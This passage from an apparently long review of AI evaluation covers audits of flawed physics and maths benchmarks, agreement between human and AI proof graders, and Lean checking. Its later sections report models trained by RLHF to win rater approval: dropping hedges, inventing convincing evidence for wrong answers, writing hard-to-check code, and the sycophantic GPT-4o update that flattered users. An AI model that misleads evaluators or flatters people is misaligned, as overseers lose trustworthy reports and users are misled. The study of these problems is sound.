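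The reviewers were clearly not just copying the AI's verdict. Two people independently reviewed 196 questions from four physics benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues audited this way, and they gave different verdicts on 56 of them (29%). Most of these disputes were about whether to blame the question or the grader, and only 22 were about whether the model had made a mistake. A third reviewer settled every dispute, but if all three found the same bad argument convincing, the error would have remained.

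The team used a more careful procedure on two other benchmarks. CMT-Benchmark has 50 questions about the theory of solids and liquids, and CritPt is a set of research-style physics problems, of which the team reviewed 56. Specialists had to outline their own approach to each problem before reading any reference solution, and they checked every problem, whether or not a model had failed it. They could use AI tools but had to verify the results themselves. They found faults in 30 of the 50 CMT questions and 21 of the 56 CritPt problems.

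The CritPt scores deserve more suspicion than the fault counts. The benchmark's official answers are secret, so the reviewers derived their own. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 83% against these answers even before anyone repaired a question, compared with an officially reported 32% on the full set of 70. Part of that gap could exist because reviewers relied on AI and ended up with its answers. A separate audit makes this less likely to be the main explanation. Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problems, and its own Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88% on the corrected version, though Anthropic also has an interest in a high score.

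Reviewers can check many corrections without trusting the model. Anyone can confirm that the stars question can't have a negative answer. Another faulty question, from the PRISM-Physics benchmark, didn't give the speed or distance needed to calculate how long an electron took to reach a detector. Finding one bad line in a long solution is difficult, but checking that line once someone has pointed to it may take a minute. The risk of accepting a wrong correction is greatest when the model's objection is long and technical, because the reviewer has to either redo the work or trust the model.

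### Errors that the model and the key share

An audit that examines only disagreements can't find a question on which the model and the key give the same wrong answer. In CMT-Benchmark, the specialists checked all 50 questions and found 30 faulty. GPT-5.6-Sol matched the original key on 61% of the 50, or about 30 in an average attempt. Only 20 questions were sound, so at least 10 of those matches were on faulty ones. An audit of the model's failures in one such attempt would have missed at least a third of the faulty questions.

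Some of these matches may be harmless, because many of the faults were missing assumptions, and a model that guesses the intended one will match a key that is correct for the intended question. In other cases, the model may be getting credit for a wrong answer.

Correcting only the disputed questions biases scores upward, because it removes errors that lowered the model's score but leaves errors that raised it. The Yale team did not check the 104 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam on which GPT-5.6-Sol's answer matched the answer key. The 86 faulty questions they found, 43% of the total, are therefore a minimum, and the corrected score of 79% may be somewhat too high.

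How much this matters depends on the type of answer. Wrong answers to a yes/no question always match, but wrong answers that are large numbers or long formulas usually match only if something misled both solvers, such as a mistake in a published paper. This bias is probably small for FrontierMath and larger for multiple-choice tests. Measuring it takes little work, because reviewers can check a random sample of the questions on which the model and the key agree. If they check 100 and find no errors, the error rate among such questions is very likely below 3%.

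### Whether people can still write the questions

In 2026 some researchers argued that AI testing is entering a "post-comprehension" period, in which people can no longer reliably write questions hard enough for the best models, supply the correct answers or check the models' work.

The Leipzig questions support the part about writing. In May 2026, ten models each tried the 100 questions once, and 41 questions remained unsolved. By the end of September, after further attempts and newer models, only one had never been solved. The best score in a single run rose from 44 to 91, though the later models could also search the web and run code. Stump and colleagues conclude that writing questions based on published research "has reached its limits" as a way to test the best models.

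However, their rules excluded the harder material by barring contributors from relying on unpublished results, which many would have preferred to use. Chandra and colleagues likewise advised their physicists to publish important results directly instead of turning them into test questions. Hard questions still exist in physics, where Ansari and colleagues tried AI agents on several open problems and could not fully solve any of them. But in mathematics, AI agents have solved several important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

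FrontierMath is the best evidence that experts struggle to supply correct answers. Specialists wrote the problems and other specialists reviewed them, but 42% still had errors. In *TheoPhysEval*, by contrast, physicists and a model agreed on 49 of 50 answers that nobody could have guessed, once the key allowed for unclear conventions in two questions. Experts can evidently still produce a sound key for calculations that take about a day, but we don't know whether they can for calculations that take a month.

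The claim about checking seems too strong for these tests. People confirmed or rejected the models' objections, and sometimes found a third answer. But in most of these audits, AI chose what people reviewed or helped them judge it, so their verdicts were not fully independent of the kind of system being tested. An open problem has no answer key, and the model's solution is usually a proof, so someone has to judge the argument itself.

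## Grading mathematical proofs

Grading a short final answer is mostly a matter of comparing it with an answer key, provided the key is correct. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a Google model compared 800 answers to olympiad problems with a key and reached the same verdict as human graders on all but nine. Proofs are much harder to grade. When a problem begins "prove that", every attempt ends with the same correct statement, so the grader has to judge the steps before it.

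### What a proof grader has to do

A model can give the correct final answer without proving it. One of the Google team's problems asks for every strictly increasing function *g* that takes all real values and satisfies *g*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*(*x*) + 20*x*. OpenAI's o3 tried straight-line functions, found that *g*(*x*) = 5*x* works, and declared it the only solution. That is correct, but o3 gave no reason why a curved function couldn't also work, which is the hard part of the problem. A competition grader would give o3 almost no marks, though it would get full marks if only the final answer were checked.

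*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' scores fall when judges require a correct proof as well as a correct final answer. On a set of competition problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its score and o3 lost almost 30%.

An error in a proof can be hard to find because it is often the only one. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) collected 77 research-level problems from mathematicians and examined models' attempts at them. A wrong proof typically contained a single false claim or unjustified assumption, stated confidently and sometimes attributed to a "well-known result". Different models sometimes used the same false shortcut, so comparing their proofs could make a mistake look correct.

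A grader who finds a gap in a proof must decide how much it matters. Every proof leaves out steps, and a step that a specialist fills in without noticing may be exactly what a student exercise is meant to test. The grader also has to know the literature, because research proofs cite theorems without proving them, and models sometimes cite theorems that don't exist.

Experts find AI-written proofs especially tiring to check. First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI on research problems whose solutions they have not published. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the organizers found some of the first round's solutions nearly impossible to vet, so they brought in human referees for the second. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, says the models make mistakes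 that no person who understood the vocabulary would make. Referees therefore have to check the basics of an AI-written proof as well as the new ideas, whereas in a colleague's paper they can usually take fluent use of advanced terms as a sign that the basics are sound.

### How often expert graders agree

To check how reliable the grades were, Schmitt and colleagues had several mathematicians independently grade models' answers to 18 questions, which produced 144 pairs of judgments. The graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. If graders saw faulty logic in about 40% of answers, chance alone would produce 52% agreement, and kappa would be only about 0.3. They gave the same score for overall progress, on a scale from 0 to 3, 56.2% of the time (kappa 0.40).

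In some of these disagreements, the second grader failed an answer for citing a result they had never heard of, although the result was real and applied. This should happen less often in the benchmark's official grades, because the person who wrote each question grades the answers to it. But models have read far more widely than any one mathematician, and even the expert graders were sometimes surprised. One admitted they had not known a model's correct solution, although it was "relatively fundamental".

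Graders agree more when they only judge whether a competition proof is correct. Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. The judges marked 5,062 AI-written proofs, of which 43% were correct. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies a kappa of about 0.8.

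If the judges' errors were independent, each judge would be wrong about 5% of the time, since two such judges would agree about 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). The true error rate is probably higher. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error in the proof, but careful readers often miss the same errors, and when both judges missed one, it was counted as agreement.

Partial credit is harder to agree on. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), experts scored 435 competition proofs from 0 to 7, the scale used at the IMO. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the same scale for 48 solutions with deliberately planted errors. The problems came from the 2025 United States olympiad.

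| Study | Scale | Same grade | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Right or wrong | 90.4% | – |
| Ma and colleagues | 0–7 | not reported | 87.5% |
| Ospanov and colleagues | 0–7 | 58% | 85% |
| Schmitt and colleagues | 0–3 | 56.2% | 89.6% |

The difficulty of the mathematics doesn't fully explain why graders disagree. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* that people grading university calculus quizzes also disagreed, especially about borderline or unconventional answers.

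### How AI graders compare

In 2025, AI graders reached the level of a single competition judge at deciding whether a proof is correct. GPT-5's verdicts matched the labels in the Open Proof Corpus 90.8% of the time. If those labels are 95% accurate and GPT-5's errors are independent of the judges', then GPT-5 is also about 95% accurate by the measured-accuracy formula. The errors are probably not fully independent, because the judges had seen AI-written notes on possible flaws in many of the proofs.

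Luong and colleagues reported results that look even better. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 840 solutions by 14 models to 60 problems, using a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. Its average score for each model correlated with the human graders' average at 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones.

An AI grader whose average grades correlate highly with human averages can be good enough to rank models but unreliable on any one proof. Averaging over 30 problems shrinks random errors by a factor of about 5.5, and a grader who gave every solution one point too many would still have a perfect correlation. In a separate test, Luong and colleagues asked models to sort single solutions into four categories, without a reference solution or guidelines. The best model, o3, chose the human grader's category 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

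Models grade proofs much more accurately when they have reference material. In the study by Ma and colleagues, o3's grades were within one point of the experts' on 76.5% of proofs when it had a reference solution and a marking scheme, but on only 49.5% when it had neither. Without them, its grades were also 0.9 points too high on average. This seriously limits the use of model graders in research mathematics, where a new result has no reference solution.

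These models are now old, but newer results still favor the experts on partial credit. In October 2026, Ospanov and colleagues reported testing 20 models on their 48 flawed solutions. The two experts had a weighted kappa of 0.76 with each other, which counts near misses as partial agreement, and no model agreed with the expert grades that closely. Kappa rose 26% over an earlier AI grader when the model first argued for each possible grade and then repeatedly judged which argument was fairest. However, the test covers only six problems, and its solutions are altered versions of standard ones, so it provides little evidence about unusual proofs.

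The gap may be smaller in other areas of mathematics. In *GTBench* (2026), which covers graph theory, kappa was 0.52 to 0.57 between two experts and 0.48 to 0.64 between an expert and an AI judge. But the experts and the judge sometimes disagreed about what was wrong with a proof. On one topic, the experts mostly blamed invented facts, while the judge blamed the wrong choice of algorithm.

### The 121 disputed proofs

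*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, August 2026) used a stronger model to decide who was right when human and AI graders disagreed about a proof. Three inexpensive models graded 1,000 olympiad proofs that human experts had already graded for Google. Each model saw a reference solution, and a proof passed only if all three gave it at least 6 points out of 7.

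The AI judges and the human graders disagreed on 121 proofs. The judges passed 45 that people had failed and failed 76 that people had passed. Grayzel then had GPT-5.5, a stronger model than any of the three AI judges, regrade 40 of these proofs without seeing the earlier grades. Its grades matched the AI judges' on 18 of them, or 45%.

This result is compatible with almost any answer to who was right. Suppose the human graders were right in a share *h* of the disputes, and GPT-5.5 judges disputed proofs correctly with probability *q*, whichever side is right. GPT-5.5 then sides with the AI judges in *h*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *h*)*q* of cases. If *q* is 0.9, a figure of 45% implies that the human graders were right about 56% of the time. If *q* is 0.55, it implies that they were always right, and if *q* is 0.45, it implies that they were always wrong. Disputed proofs are probably the difficult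 ones, so even a model that is excellent at judging ordinary proofs could well have an accuracy near 50% on them.

GPT-5.5 may also make the same errors as the AI judges, which would make its support for them weaker evidence than an independent expert's. With only 40 proofs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 31% to 60%.

Many of the disputes reflected the grading scale more than disagreement about whether the proof was correct. In 32 of the 45 cases where the AI judges passed a proof that people had failed, the human grade was 4 or 5. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to give a mostly correct proof with a gap either a 1 or a 6, and 6 was a pass. GPT-5.5 had the same restriction. When it agreed with the human graders that one of these proofs should fail, it gave 0 or 1, so it often still disagreed with them about how good the proof was.

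Other disputes were about the rules of the competition. In its explanations, GPT-5.5 typically accepted the broad argument and focused on one technical point, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. More mathematical ability doesn't settle that question, because the answer depends on what the graders have agreed to allow.

Grayzel also compared the inexpensive models with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 of the proofs. The stronger models matched the human pass-or-fail decisions 85.5% and 84% of the time, no better than the best inexpensive model (87.5%). The reference solutions may have made the task easy enough for all of the models. But errors or unwritten conventions in the human grades would also limit how closely any model could match them.

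### Where AI graders go wrong

The best-documented failure is giving credit to proofs that only look complete. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading over 1,300 AI-written proofs at the advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Two experts graded the answers to each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven AI judges then graded the same proofs. The table shows three of these judges, and the figures marked "about" are derived from the other figures.

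| Grader | Share of all proofs passed | Share passed of those experts failed | Share failed of those experts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' overall pass rate, but only because its wrong passes and wrong failures partly canceled out. GPT-5.2 Pro was the strongest judge, but it still passed more than a third of the proofs that experts had failed. Grayzel's three judges passed only 7% of the proofs that people had failed, but rejected 22% of those that people had passed. These judges had to be unanimous, and they were grading olympiad problems with reference solutions.

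Appearance seems to influence the weaker judges. Llama 4 Maverick tended to give higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, while GPT-5.2 Pro did not. Luong and colleagues describe a proof that their grader accepted even though it relied, in effect, on the false claim that if *A* is at least *B* and at least *C*, then *B* must be at least *C*. (Five is at least one and at least three, but one is not at least three.) The false step appeared among correct inequalities and looked much like them.

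Some of the AI judges' leniency in QEDBench may reflect experts grading more strictly than their rubric required. The rubric did not penalize the use of advanced theorems, but the experts often took off half the marks or more when a proof used one to avoid the main derivation. An AI judge that followed the rubric and passed such a proof would have counted as too lenient.

AI graders can also be too harsh on correct proofs that take an unusual route. In another of the Google team's examples, a model found a solution unlike anything in the marking guidelines. One of its lemmas was false as stated because the model had omitted the condition that a line segment keeps a fixed slope. With that condition, the lemma was easy to prove and the rest of the solution worked, so the human grader gave the solution 6 out of 7. The AI grader correctly identified the lemma as false, but it overestimated how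 much that mattered and gave no credit. In QEDBench, several AI judges were also harsher than the experts when grading complex analysis, where specialists routinely skip standard steps.

Unusual routes are common in AI-written proofs. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 proved all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* three times, and about 27% of its final proofs took a valid route different from the traditional one. An AI judge marked 29 of the original 1,395 proofs as wrong. Experts overturned 3 of those verdicts, where the judge had apparently faulted a correct proof for departing from the reference. So the judge was usually right when it reported an error, and it accepted hundreds of unfamiliar routes. But these theorems are ancient, and Claude tended to depart from Euclid on the more complicated propositions, so we might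 expect more mistaken rejections in research.

Researchers have also tested whether AI judges are more lenient toward proofs from their own model family, and have found little effect. After adjusting for the quality of the proofs and the strictness of each judge, Gonzalez and colleagues put the effect between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. Grayzel found that a DeepSeek judge was slightly less strict with proofs by another DeepSeek model than with proofs by rival models, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

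### Proofs that a program checks

Mathematicians can avoid most of these problems by writing the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author spells out every step precisely enough for a program to verify that it follows from earlier ones. A cited theorem must already be in Lean's library, or the author must prove it too, so a grader's unfamiliarity with the literature doesn't matter. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem as stated is true, barring a bug in Lean.

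Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, each written as a formal statement in Lean. Five models each attempted every problem once, and a program checked the results. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other models solved none. No mathematician had to read the 340 attempts to determine these scores.

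People still have to check that each formal statement means what the mathematician intended. These statements are easy to get wrong, as the 11 faulty translations from the *Annals of Mathematics* showed. For the Erdős problems, 50 of the statements came from an existing Google project, and Epoch AI had an AI model write the other 18. Those 18 passed an initial review, but at the launch in September 2026 Epoch AI was still looking for Lean experts to check them.

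In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026), participants had to solve an equation in remainders, 12*x* ≡ 9 (mod 15), and prove the answer in Lean. The solutions are the numbers of the form 5*n* + 2. One participant proved that every solution has this form, but not that every number of this form is a solution. Lean accepted the proof because the participant's statement was true. It would also have accepted a proof that every solution is a whole number, which is true but doesn't solve the equation. A human grader noticed the missing half and marked the work incorrect.

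Checking a formal statement is usually much less work than checking a proof. The statement may be only a few lines long, and once experts have approved it, they can use it to test any number of attempts. They have to check it carefully, though, because a model that makes many attempts may find a proof that depends on a mistake in the statement. Disproofs need particular care, since a formal statement that omits an assumption may be false even though the intended conjecture is true.

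We learn much less from a failed attempt in Lean than from a successful one, because the model may have found the right argument but been unable to formalize it. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in ordinary language, solved four times as many problems from one undergraduate competition as the best model writing in Lean. Models have since improved at formalization, but formalizing a proof can still take an enormous amount of work. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that was not yet in Lean's library.

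Referees also judge much that Lean doesn't check, such as whether a proof credits earlier work and whether a reader could learn anything from it. First Proof's referees graded solutions as flawless, publishable with minor revisions, publishable with major revisions, or rejected. The Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences notes that some solutions needed revision only because their citations were inadequate. Li and colleagues quote an open letter from September 2026 in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, argue that solving problems is only a means to understanding.

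Lean also can't determine whether a theorem was worth proving, which is a matter of judgment. Many of Erdős's problems turned out to be easy once someone tried them, so Epoch AI asked Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the main catalog of them, to choose difficult and important ones. He picked about a tenth of those still unsolved. Epoch AI expects other mathematicians to question some of his choices.

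## Raters who accept confident wrong answers

Fluent answers can mislead human raters, much as proofs that only look complete sometimes fool AI graders. Raters often have only a few minutes for each answer and may know little about its subject. If confident wording makes most of them accept the same wrong answers, their errors are bias rather than noise, so hiring more raters won't remove them.

### When a larger panel does worse

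Suppose a chatbot gives a fluent wrong answer that 60% of raters would accept. If three raters vote on it, all three accept it with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two accept it with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority therefore accepts it 65% of the time, slightly more often than a single rater would. With 11 raters the figure is 75%, and with 101 it is 98%.

Now suppose only half of the chatbot's wrong answers are this convincing. The other half are obviously wrong, and each rater accepts them only 10% of the time.

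| Raters voting | Obvious errors accepted | Fluent errors accepted | All errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| 3 | 3% | 65% | 34% |
| 11 | under 0.1% | 75% | 38% |
| 101 | almost none | 98% | 49% |

Three raters do slightly better than one because they catch more of the obvious errors. Once a panel catches nearly all of those, adding raters only makes it more likely to accept the fluent ones. A panel of 101 accepts almost half of the wrong answers, even though the average rater rejects 65% of them. If the raters' errors were independent, the panel would accept only about one in a thousand.

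### How confident wording hides factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether confident wording makes errors harder to notice. They had five language models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They varied the style of some answers with hidden instructions, including one to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" and another to sound cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Several crowdworkers checked each answer for factual errors, and the study used the majority view. The researchers then checked a sample more carefully to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

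| Style of answer | Share with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Share with factual errors, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported errors 57% as often as the authors did in cautious answers, 21% as often in ordinary ones and 9% as often in assertive ones. They found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the authors found the most. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

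The authors checked only 300 answers for factual errors, about 60 in each of five styles, so their rates are rough. The percentages in the last column represent only about 6, 12 and 14 wrong answers, and the difference between ordinary and assertive answers in that column could easily be due to chance. The authors also knew what they were testing. But the gap between their counts and the crowdworkers' is too wide for these problems to explain all of it.

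The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but had little reason to spend long doing so. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked for seven kinds of error. Their median pay came to more than £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

The crowdworkers also seem to have judged an answer's facts partly by their overall impression of it. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer written for a different request. Such an answer deserves low marks for relevance, but its facts are no less accurate. The crowdworkers still marked it down for factual errors. They agreed with each other fairly well about factual errors, with a chance-corrected score of 0.64, but raters who overlook the same thing will also agree, as the radiologists did.

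When other crowdworkers rated overall quality, factual errors lowered the scores they gave much less than refusals did. Quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), but that alone doesn't show that raters reward assertiveness, since better answers may sound more assertive.

### Raters penalize doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that raters disfavor hedging but don't favor emphatic wording. They searched several public datasets of preferred and rejected answers for emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" and hedges such as "I think". Emphatic phrases were slightly more common in the rejected answers (2.95%) than in the preferred ones (2.72%), and so were hedges (5.02% against 4.47%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

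These comparisons don't account for whether the answers were right, and some of the penalty for hedging may be deserved. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chatbots to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, the hedged answers were right 32% of the time and the emphatic ones 53%. A rater with no time to check might reasonably treat a hedge as a sign that the answer is wrong. But a model can avoid the penalty by leaving out the hedge, without becoming more accurate.

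A plain statement is enough for people to trust an answer. In a trivia game about obscure capital cities, 25 participants saw only the first words of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic, just as often when it was plain, such as "The answer is", and only about 10% of the time when it was hedged. The participants were all in the United States, but *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports overreliance in other languages too.

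### How a reward model passes the penalty on

In RLHF, the model that predicts raters' choices is called a reward model. It gives each answer a score, and its training adjusts the scores until preferred answers tend to get higher ones. In the usual version, if two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

Raters' random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a small, consistent dislike of hedging doesn't, so the reward model learns to score hedged answers lower.

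Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model on opening words with no answer attached. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the formula above, the gap between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a preference of more than 99% for the plain ones. The raters' preference was much weaker, probably because the answers they compared also differed in many other ways. When two answers differ only in a hedge, even a small penalty for hedging can decide which scores higher.

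If a chatbot in training is unsure of an answer, dropping "I think" raises its score as reliably as learning the right answer would, and is much easier. Zhou and colleagues' findings on older GPT and Llama models fit this account. Versions without RLHF hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases, and versions with RLHF did the opposite.

Newer reward models also penalize hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one from Zhou's study and one that led a major benchmark for reward models. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with a hedge. Adding a hedge to the right answer reduced their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

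However, developers can correct a bias once they know about it. The oldest of the five models favored long answers, while several newer ones penalized them, apparently because their developers had selected training data to remove the older bias and overcorrected. Fein and colleagues also reduced the penalty for hedging by removing the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates hedged from direct wording, with little loss of general accuracy. Afterward, the models still preferred direct wording on questions they had ranked correctly, but preferred hedged wording on those they had ranked wrongly.

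### Training for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how such training affects the people who check the answers. They trained small models on two tasks. In the first, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. One version learned from a general reward model based on chatbot users' preferences, and another from one based on people's judgments of similar arguments. In the second task, a model wrote short programs. The researchers rewarded it when a program passed its two easiest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

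The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from a model before or after RLHF.

| Task | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after |
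|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' true correctness barely changed. With the general reward it went from about 52% to about 50%, so an evaluation based on approval would have shown progress where there was none. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators became less accurate than chance. On the reading task, training also raised the share of wrong answers they accepted from below half to above half, and above half, a majority vote tends to accept more wrong answers than a single evaluator does. If every wrong answer were equally convincing, a majority of 11 evaluators would have accepted 27% of them before task-specific training and 85% afterward.

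The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on a few tests they wrote themselves. One trained model's program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

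The time limit probably made the reading results worse. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), and few people could read more than a quarter of that in three minutes. Wen and colleagues did not test how more time or greater skill would change the results, and they studied only two kinds of task.

A more serious objection concerns the training. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* examines the study's code and reports that neither reward model for the reading task received the story. The model being trained received only the beginning, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. About 30% of the programming problems were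 also incomplete. The first author replied that the judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either, but the critics point out that those judges had other help.

The critics then repeated the training with the general reward, giving both models the full story. They also used a newer model and had it reason step by step. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, correctness stayed near chance.

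These results cast serious doubt on the idea that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading without making them more accurate. But the critics did not repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know how convincing the better model's remaining errors would have been. And despite the flaws in training, the people who judged the original answers still accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong ones, even with the story in front of them. The original experiment is best read as a test of what happens when a model can't find the right answer and its reward can't detect a wrong one. Developers may face a milder version of this problem when raters judge work they can't check.

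### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described a failure of this kind in ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that made the model much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it found they sometimes favor agreeable answers. It believes this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report how much each change contributed. Its first statement,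 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

User ratings also helped the update pass its final review. Users in a trial before the launch seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the positive results from users and automated tests. It later said this was "the wrong call". A larger trial would probably have made the launch look safer, because it would have measured more precisely how much users liked the flattery.

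Many of those users may have accurately reported enjoying an answer. The error was to treat their enjoyment as evidence that the answer was good for them.

### Whether time, sources and subject knowledge help

These results may be due more to hurried raters than to the limits of human judgment. There is good evidence that care helps. Hosking and colleagues found many errors that crowdworkers had missed, and the answer key for Wen's reading questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. But those groups were not reading a model's argument for the wrong answer, so their success doesn't show how well unlimited time protects raters against a persuasive argument.

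Studies of citations suggest that subject knowledge helps too. In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of chatbots that search the web, users preferred answers with more citations, and they favored irrelevant citations almost as strongly as ones that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). In *SciArena* (2025), where people compared answers to questions about scientific literature, voters clearly preferred answers whose citations supported the claims. Answer length also influenced them less (a coefficient of 0.14, compared with 0.33 in *Search Arena*). The *SciArena* voters presumably knew more about their subjects than typical web users, but the questions and answers also differed, so knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

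*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of research answers penalized citations that didn't match the reference list. They also preferred answers with fewer citations, as long as the citations were varied. This is encouraging, although a mismatched reference is much easier to notice than a real source that doesn't support a claim.

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators with three levels of expertise compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to real questions about drug treatment. They favored the physicians' answers even though ChatGPT's were longer, with a median of 186 words compared with 77. But each group recognized at least 69 of the 70 chatbot answers as AI-written, and some evaluators may have marked them down for that reason.

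Experts can still miss a lot, as the researchers in *DeepFact* did with claims on their own topics. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics evaluated chatbot answers. They relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, and accepted well-written wrong answers. Because the study had only three evaluators, it is weak evidence about experts in general.

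Reading more closely helps only if the text contains some sign of the error. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tried to separate right from wrong among 3,019 confident short answers from a small model that runs on Apple devices. Using 15 visible features, including length, hedging and readability, they got an AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance. They tested no human raters. A knowledgeable person could recognize some errors from the content, but someone judging by style alone could hardly have told the right answers from the wrong ones.

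People can also miss a correction in an answer. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), English, German and Chinese speakers read AI responses to false statements. Most of the models' ways of objecting did not reliably convey that the statement was false. A rater who misses such an objection may give it no credit, even if it is the most accurate part of the answer.

Practice with feedback can teach people when to trust a model's wording. In another version of the trivia game, participants learned after each round whether they had been right to rely on the AI. When the AI used emphatic wording only for correct answers and hedges only for wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. In a third version, the AI gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, and participants made the right choice in only 76% of those rounds. In the later rounds, the AI's wording was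 reliable again, but participants still made the right choice only 86% of the time.

None of these studies gave the same persuasive errors to raters with different amounts of time or knowledge, so we can't say how much of either would be enough to catch them. Developers can also give raters an AI's critique of each answer, which may help them spend their limited time on the claims most likely to be wrong.

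## Estimating the truth from annotators who disagree

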